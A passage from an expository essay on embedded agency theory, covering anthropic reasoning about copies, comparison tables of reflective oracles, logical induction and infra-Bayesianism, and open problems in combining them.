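This restriction is a serious drawback, since preventing suffering is among the most common goals people have. It is also hard to remove, because it comes from the same comparison that lets the agent find itself. A version without the restriction would need a different test for whether a program is running.

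### One copy or ten

An agent that searches its model for its own program may find it in several places. The last of the seven problems, anthropic reasoning, concerns what an agent should believe when it doesn't know how many copies of it exist.

Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the experimenter runs an agent's program only in room 1. If it lands tails, the experimenter runs the same program in rooms 1 to 10, which look identical from inside. The agent wakes up knowing this. What probability should it assign to tails?

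Filan describes the two usual views. The first, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption, says that a universe with ten copies of the agent is no more likely than a universe with one, so the answer is 1/2. The agent was going to wake up either way, so waking up is no evidence. The second, called the self-indication assumption, says that a universe with ten copies is ten times as likely to be the agent's own, so the answer is 10/11.

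We can't choose between them by counting frequencies, because tails comes up in half of the tosses but in ten elevenths of the awakenings. In 1,000 repetitions, about 500 tosses land heads and produce 500 awakenings, and about 500 land tails and produce 5,000.

Each answer also has an odd consequence. Suppose the agent opens the door and sees that it is in room 1. This was certain if the coin landed heads, but if it landed tails, any given copy had only a one in ten chance of being there. An agent that began by giving tails a probability of 1/2 must now lower it to 1/11, and so be confident that a fair coin landed heads. An agent that began at 10/11 returns to 1/2, but it was already confident of tails on waking, when it had learned only that it existed.

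Infra-Bayesian physicalism gives no weight to the number of identical copies. Kosoy defended this to Filan with a series of cases. Two servers running the same AI in separate rooms seem to be two copies, and perhaps they still are if they stand side by side. But a single computer might calculate every byte twice to guard against errors, or have thicker wires, and there is no clear point at which two copies become one. Kosoy considers only whether the universe runs the program on a given input.

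By this test, neither waking up nor seeing the number 1 favours heads or tails, because the universe runs the program on both inputs whichever way the coin lands. But copies that see different things count separately, so their number can matter. If every room displayed a random six-digit number, any given number would be about ten times as likely to appear somewhere after tails as after heads. The answer therefore depends on whether the rooms are exactly alike, which seems too small a detail to make so large a difference.

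More computing power would help with only part of this. Soares's bounded predictor rules out its own existence because its hypotheses run faster than it does, and an agent with a reflective oracle avoids that problem. But suppose such an agent has an exact model of the universe and knows that the coin landed tails. It can work out that a red light is about to come on in room 4 and a green light in each of the other nine. It still doesn't know which colour it will see, because the same program is doing the same calculation in all ten rooms and reaches the same conclusion in each.

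## Do these difficulties have one cause, and do their answers combine?

The agent in the ten rooms has an exact model of its universe and unlimited computing power, but it still can't tell which light it will see. It faces only one of the difficulties of embedded agents. Most of the other difficulties can also occur alone, so one way to look for a common cause is to remove an agent's limitations until a single difficulty remains.

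### Removing limitations

| Agent and world | Difficulty that remains | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with unlimited computing power plays matching pennies against an equal. | Self-reference | Each player's move depends on what the other expects. |
| A chess player knows the rules and wonders whether White can force a win. | Logical uncertainty | The answer takes too long to calculate. |
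| A lamp comes on exactly when the posted forecast gives "on" a probability of one half or less. | Self-reference | The lamp reacts to the forecast. |
| An agent with unlimited computing power watches a fair coin from outside and considers only biases of one third and two thirds. | Non-realizability | The true hypothesis is missing. |
| An agent with unlimited computing power has ten copies in identical rooms. | Self-location | The same calculation happens in several places. |
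| An agent with unlimited computing power, outside its world, wants a gas to stay warm. | Translating a goal | Nothing in the agent's model is labelled "temperature". |

The table has no row for multi-level models because an agent with unlimited computing power could always use its most detailed model. More computing power would also help the chess player, but it would help in none of the table's other cases. For example, the lamp's whole world is a single bit, yet no posted forecast of it is ever accurate.

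Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, also argues that some problems of embeddedness have nothing to do with limits on computation. One example, credited to Samuel Alexander, is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory, which makes it depart from its plan. Even with its unlimited computing power, AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its own actions and never predicts them.

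Wyeth also sees a difficulty with removing the limits on computation. Every agent inside a universe with limited computation is limited too, so a theory of unlimited embedded agents might be a "theory of nothing". One could let the agent's computing power and the world's grow together, but the result may depend on which grows faster. If two deterministic programs play matching pennies and only one gets faster, it will eventually simulate the other and win every round. Self-reference remains a problem for both players only if they stay roughly equal in speed.

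The table shows that most of these difficulties can arise without embeddedness, but they could still share a cause in an agent like Emmy, just as flu can cause both a fever and a cough even though each has other causes. Being part of the world isn't enough to produce every difficulty, though. Wolpert's computer is part of its universe and has an exact model of it. An astronomer doesn't change the stars by predicting them. An agent that knows it has no copies has no doubt about which copy it is, and an agent that cares only about a number on one of its inputs has no goal to translate. Each difficulty needs a different further condition. Realistic agents meet several of these conditions at once because their world is large, hard to calculate and full of other agents.

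### What the difficulties share

Three of the problems are alike in that none of the agent's hypotheses is right, but they differ in what happens when someone tries to add a correct one. The agent with two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin needs only a third, that the bias is one half. In arithmetic, no suitable hypothesis can be added, because every computable set of beliefs disagrees with some theorem. In matching pennies, adding the players' best responses to their hypotheses changes what the best responses are.

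Demski and Garrabrant treat arithmetic as another world larger than the agent, since its tree of logical consequences is too large for anything to contain. This stretches the idea of size, because arithmetic is too large for every computer, including one outside its world, so embeddedness adds nothing to the difficulty. Chess, by contrast, is a finite game that a large enough computer could solve, and the player's hypothesis about the rules is already correct. Logical uncertainty therefore covers both questions that no program could settle in general and questions that would merely take too long, and only the first kind resembles a missing hypothesis.

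The solutions to self-reference and logical uncertainty are more alike than the problems are. When an event happens only if its forecast is below some threshold, reflective oracles and logical inductors both settle at the threshold. The oracle does this by answering at random, while the inductor's price comes too close to the threshold for any efficient trader to compute which side it is on. The reflective universal inductor of Meulemans and colleagues likewise answers at random only when its forecast exactly equals the threshold in the question.

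The connection is real but only weak evidence of a common cause, because fixed-point theorems apply wherever two things depend on each other. They are also used to prove that games have Nash equilibria and that markets have prices at which supply meets demand. They don't help the agent in the ten rooms or help us find the temperature in an unlabelled program.

### Coarse models as credal sets

There is also a connection between multi-level models and non-realizability. A coarse model leaves details out, and a credal set leaves part of the world unspecified, so one can translate the first into the second. Let *f* be the function that turns a detailed state *x* into a coarse one, and let *Q* be the coarse model's probabilities. The corresponding credal set contains every detailed distribution that agrees with *Q*:

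$$\kappa=\{\,P : P(f(x)=y)=Q(y)\ \text{for every coarse state } y\,\}$$

In the toy gas, states 1 and 2 are cold, states 3 and 4 are hot, and the coarse model gives each temperature a probability of one half. The credal set contains every distribution in which states 1 and 2 together have a probability of one half. If the agent learns that the gas is hot, the set still allows any division of probability between states 3 and 4, as it should, because the coarse model has no information about that division.

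Expressed as a credal set, the gas law includes any detailed model that agrees with it about temperature and pressure, so the gas law and the molecular model can both be true. The set is enormous, but its description can be much shorter than that of any single detailed distribution in it.

To get from the set of distributions back to a coarse model, one keeps only the events that have the same probability under every distribution in the set. This recovers the coarse model of the toy gas, but it doesn't always work. If the chance of drawing a red ball lies between 0.4 and 0.6, no event has a fixed probability except the certain and the impossible ones. The coarse model is then empty, even though the set contained information.

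Suppose instead that an agent knows that each of two coins is fair but not whether they are correlated. A model of only the first coin is a coarse model with fixed probabilities, and so is a model of only the second. The two don't combine into one finer model, because the probability that both coins land heads could be anything from zero to one half. So every coarse model gives a credal set, but a credal set may correspond to no useful coarse model, or to several that don't form a hierarchy.

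A more practical limitation is that the coarse model must be right about the coarse quantities. At 199 atmospheres the gas law's prediction is 3 or 4 percent too low, so the truth lies outside the law's credal set. The agent could use a wider set, in which the pressure may be up to 5 percent above the prediction. The worst case is then 31.5 atmospheres for a prediction of 30, and 209 for a prediction of 199. The tanks burst at 200, so an agent that plans for the worst case would heat the first tank but not the second. Natural latents and condensation provide no such warning. But someone still has to work out the 5 percent margin, and the worst-case rule doesn't determine whether the molecular model is worth the time to run.

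### What each framework covers

In the table below, "assumes away" means that a framework's assumptions exclude the difficulty, and "ignores" means that the framework does not help with it.

| Difficulty | Reflective oracles | Logical induction | Infra-Bayesianism | Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Natural latents and condensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True world missing | Handle it if the world's programs share the oracle | Handles it within arithmetic | Handles it if some credal set is true | Same as infra-Bayesianism | Assume it away |
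| Self-reference | Handle it | Handles it in the long run | Partly, by leaving reactions open | Partly | Ignore it |
| Logical uncertainty | Assume it away | Handles it in the long run | Ignores it | Partly, by leaving outputs of programs open | Assume it away |
| Several levels | Assume them away | Ignores them | Partly, through coarse credal sets | Ignores them | Partly, without a rule for switching |
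| Goals after a change of model | Assume them away by using rewards | Ignores them | Assumes them away by using rewards | Handles them by making goals refer to programs | Partly |
| Place in one's own model | Ignore it | Ignores it | Ignores it | Handles it, but restricts goals | Ignore it |

Infra-Bayesian physicalism has the fewest gaps but also the fewest proved results about learning. The two frameworks with the strongest theorems, reflective oracles and logical induction, have similar gaps in the lower half of the table. They differ most on logical uncertainty, so combining them is a natural thing to try.

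### Between an oracle and a market

In an online discussion of the work of Meulemans and colleagues, Wyeth described the reflective universal inductor as "halfway" between Solomonoff prediction with a reflective oracle and logical induction. The comparison fits in at least one way, because the universal inductor answers questions about one combined forecast instead of about single programs, which is closer to logical induction's market, where traders respond to prices.

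But the forecast still gives every program its weight without any limit on computing time, so it has the oracle's logical omniscience. Meulemans and colleagues also leave open whether a given prior determines only one such inductor. If it doesn't, agents with the same prior could make different forecasts.

Wyeth tried to approach logical uncertainty from AIXI's side by imagining an AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a reasoner with limited computing power. Wyeth dropped the idea because AIXI has so much computing power that there was little of interest to find. An agent like AIXI never has a reason to use a calculator or write notes to itself, so it is a poor starting point for a theory of when an agent should do these things.

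Combining reasoners is hard even within one framework. Sam Eisenstat asked whether the average of two logical inductors is always a logical inductor, and *The set of logical inductors is not convex* gives a counterexample. The first inductor can be any logical inductor. Each day has its own sentence: "The first inductor's price for this sentence today is below 50 cents." The first inductor's price for these sentences approaches 50 cents. The second inductor competes against more powerful traders, which have time to calculate the first inductor's prices, so it learns to price true sentences near a dollar and false ones near zero. The average of the two prices is then about 75 cents when the sentence is true and 25 cents when it is false. A simple trader can tell from the average whether the sentence is true, buy at 75 or sell at 25 accordingly, and make about 25 cents every day.

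Averaging is the standard Bayesian way to combine hypotheses. It can fail for logical inductors because their resistance to paradox depends on traders being unable to determine which side of a threshold the price is on.

### A market for incomplete hypotheses

The most complete combination is an early one. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, used the market method of logical induction to learn hypotheses that describe only part of the world. (These "incomplete models" are convex sets of distributions, like the credal sets of infra-Bayesianism.)

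Suppose an endless sequence of bits comes in matching pairs, such as 00, 11, 11, 00, and the hypothesis leaves the first bit of each pair unspecified. If the forecaster kept the probability of a match at 70 percent, a gambler who bet on matches would profit without limit. As in logical induction, the forecaster uses a fixed point to set probabilities at which the gamblers together make no profit, so the probability of a match must approach one.

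The general result covers any list of incomplete hypotheses that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. With probability one, the forecasts converge to every hypothesis on the list that is true of the world. If the list includes the hypotheses that the bits come in pairs and that every tenth bit is zero, and both are true, the forecaster will learn both. A hypothesis also doesn't have to give exact probabilities. If a sensor has three possible readings and gives a completely random one 30 percent of the time, each reading always has a probability of at least 10 percent, and the forecaster can learn this without a model of what the sensor is measuring.

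The theorem also holds if the world reacts to the forecasts. For example, if an opponent chooses the first bit of every pair to contradict the forecaster's expectation, the forecaster can't predict that bit, but it still learns that the second bit matches the first. So one method handles both a missing true hypothesis and some of the effects of self-reference.

Kosoy's *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* (2017) presents a single formalism that includes logical induction, a variant called universal induction, and incomplete hypotheses. So the mathematics of the market method doesn't depend on the subject being logic.

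Kosoy's forecasts converge in a weaker sense than those of a Bayesian whose hypotheses include the truth. A Bayesian who has learned the true hypothesis can rely on its forecasts for the whole future, but Kosoy's forecaster depends on an advance choice of roughly how far ahead its forecasts need to be reliable. Kosoy also did not account for computing time, so the forecaster may need far more of it than the world it predicts. The forecaster only makes predictions, but infra-Bayesianism later used the same kind of hypothesis to choose actions.

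MIRI's *New paper* (2018) announced this work as a contribution to naturalized induction. The work contributes to one part of that problem, learning about a world too complicated to describe. But the forecaster receives a sequence of observations, and nothing in the theorem identifies the machine that makes the forecasts.

### Adding a theory of action

Predictions about oneself create new problems once they affect decisions. Suppose an agent chooses each day between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and uses a logical inductor to predict its own choice. The agent also receives 100 dollars multiplied by the inductor's probability that it will take the five. An agent that reliably took the five would receive about 105 dollars a day. But the probability is already fixed when the agent acts, so taking the ten always pays five dollars more. If the agent sometimes experiments by picking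 a bill at random, it finds the same five-dollar advantage, because the inductor can't predict which days are experiments. The agent therefore learns to take the ten almost every time and receives little more than ten dollars a day.

Kosoy described a problem on AXRP that shows another difficulty. Omega, an excellent predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent a million dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns 499,950 dollars on average. But an agent that sees heads and updates on it refuses, because it has nothing left to gain. An agent using updateless decision theory pays, because it chooses its whole policy using its original probabilities. An infra-Bayesian agent also pays, because it keeps track of the reward in the cases that didn't happen.

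If a distant digit of π replaces the coin, with an even digit counting as heads, the agent would want to commit to paying before it calculates the digit. After calculating it, an updateless agent would have to return to its original probabilities. A logical inductor has no obvious set of beliefs to return to, because its beliefs don't come from a fixed prior by Bayesian updating. Demski and Garrabrant list combining updateless decisions with logical uncertainty as an open problem. Infra-Bayesianism's bookkeeping doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't explain how beliefs about digits should improve with calculation.

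Wyeth's own proposal combines a reflective oracle with an agent that predicts its actions as well as its observations, so the agent can learn that radiation interferes with it. It looks only one action ahead and relies on its forecast of what it will do after that, which can make it distrust itself. In the example "Sink or swim", an agent that is an excellent swimmer wants to reach another island. If it isn't sure that it would swim after jumping in, it may never jump, and so never find out. An agent that planned the whole sequence of actions would jump, but it would also plan to behave properly even where radiation would interfere with it.

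Wyeth offered a proof that an agent sufficiently confident that it will keep choosing well would act almost optimally, at least in a deterministic environment. Wyeth later withdrew the proof in a note on the post, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take, and now doubts that the theorem is true as stated. Logical induction doesn't fill this gap, because Garrabrant and colleagues' proof that an inductor trusts its future beliefs doesn't show that the swimmer can trust its future actions.

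### One root or several?

Kosoy has made the strongest case for a single cause. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy calls embedded agency closely related to non-realizability and says that an agent's reasoning about itself can be viewed as a special case of non-realizability. An agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler to compute than the agent. The agent is therefore "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space", and so is any world that contains it. A predictor such as Omega is another special case, because an agent can't predict something that is simulating it.

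Reflective oracles show that this isn't true of every conceivable agent. Wyeth and Hutter note that, with an oracle, a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions faces a realizable problem. But that version needs unlimited computing power and a shared oracle. For agents without them, Kosoy's argument is persuasive about self-reference, but it doesn't extend to the ten rooms, where the agent's hypothesis is exactly right. Kosoy's treatment of that problem, in infra-Bayesian physicalism, needs the bridge transform as well as credal sets.

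The critics who used quines against Demski and Garrabrant's premise take nearly the opposite view. One of them argued that studying self-reference doesn't require non-realizability, and that researchers could probably study all these puzzles in worlds that are finite programs. An example in "Embedded Agency" supports the point about self-reference. An agent that knows its own program and the universe's exactly chooses between five and ten dollars. It takes the five if it finds a proof that the five pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. Suppose it proved the statement "If I take the five, I get five dollars, and if I take the ten, I get nothing." It would then take the five and get five dollars. The second half of the statement would also be true, because in standard logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false. By Löb's theorem, the statement is provable, so with a long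 enough search the agent finds the proof and takes the five. It makes this mistake even though it has an exact model of the universe and enough computing power for the search.

Part of the disagreement is over what it means for an agent to have the true hypothesis. If having the right rules written down is enough, the chess player has it and suffers only from logical uncertainty. If the agent must also be able to work out what the rules imply, the chess player doesn't have it, and logical uncertainty becomes a form of non-realizability. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that the answer depends on how one defines the terms.

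Their list is largely a rearrangement of MIRI's earlier research agenda. They say the two overlap because both came from asking which aspects of real-world optimization seemed most confusing. Asking this is a good way to find gaps in a theory, but the problems it identifies need not have the same cause. The cases above fit two main causes better than one. Limited memory and computing power explain logical uncertainty, the need for coarse models and most missing hypotheses. Being inside the world explains self-location and most self-reference. The problem of translating goals doesn't depend on either cause.

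A framework can cover all these difficulties if it assumes little enough. In the most extreme model Orseau and Ring proposed in 2012, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its universe. Wyeth and Hutter write that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence.
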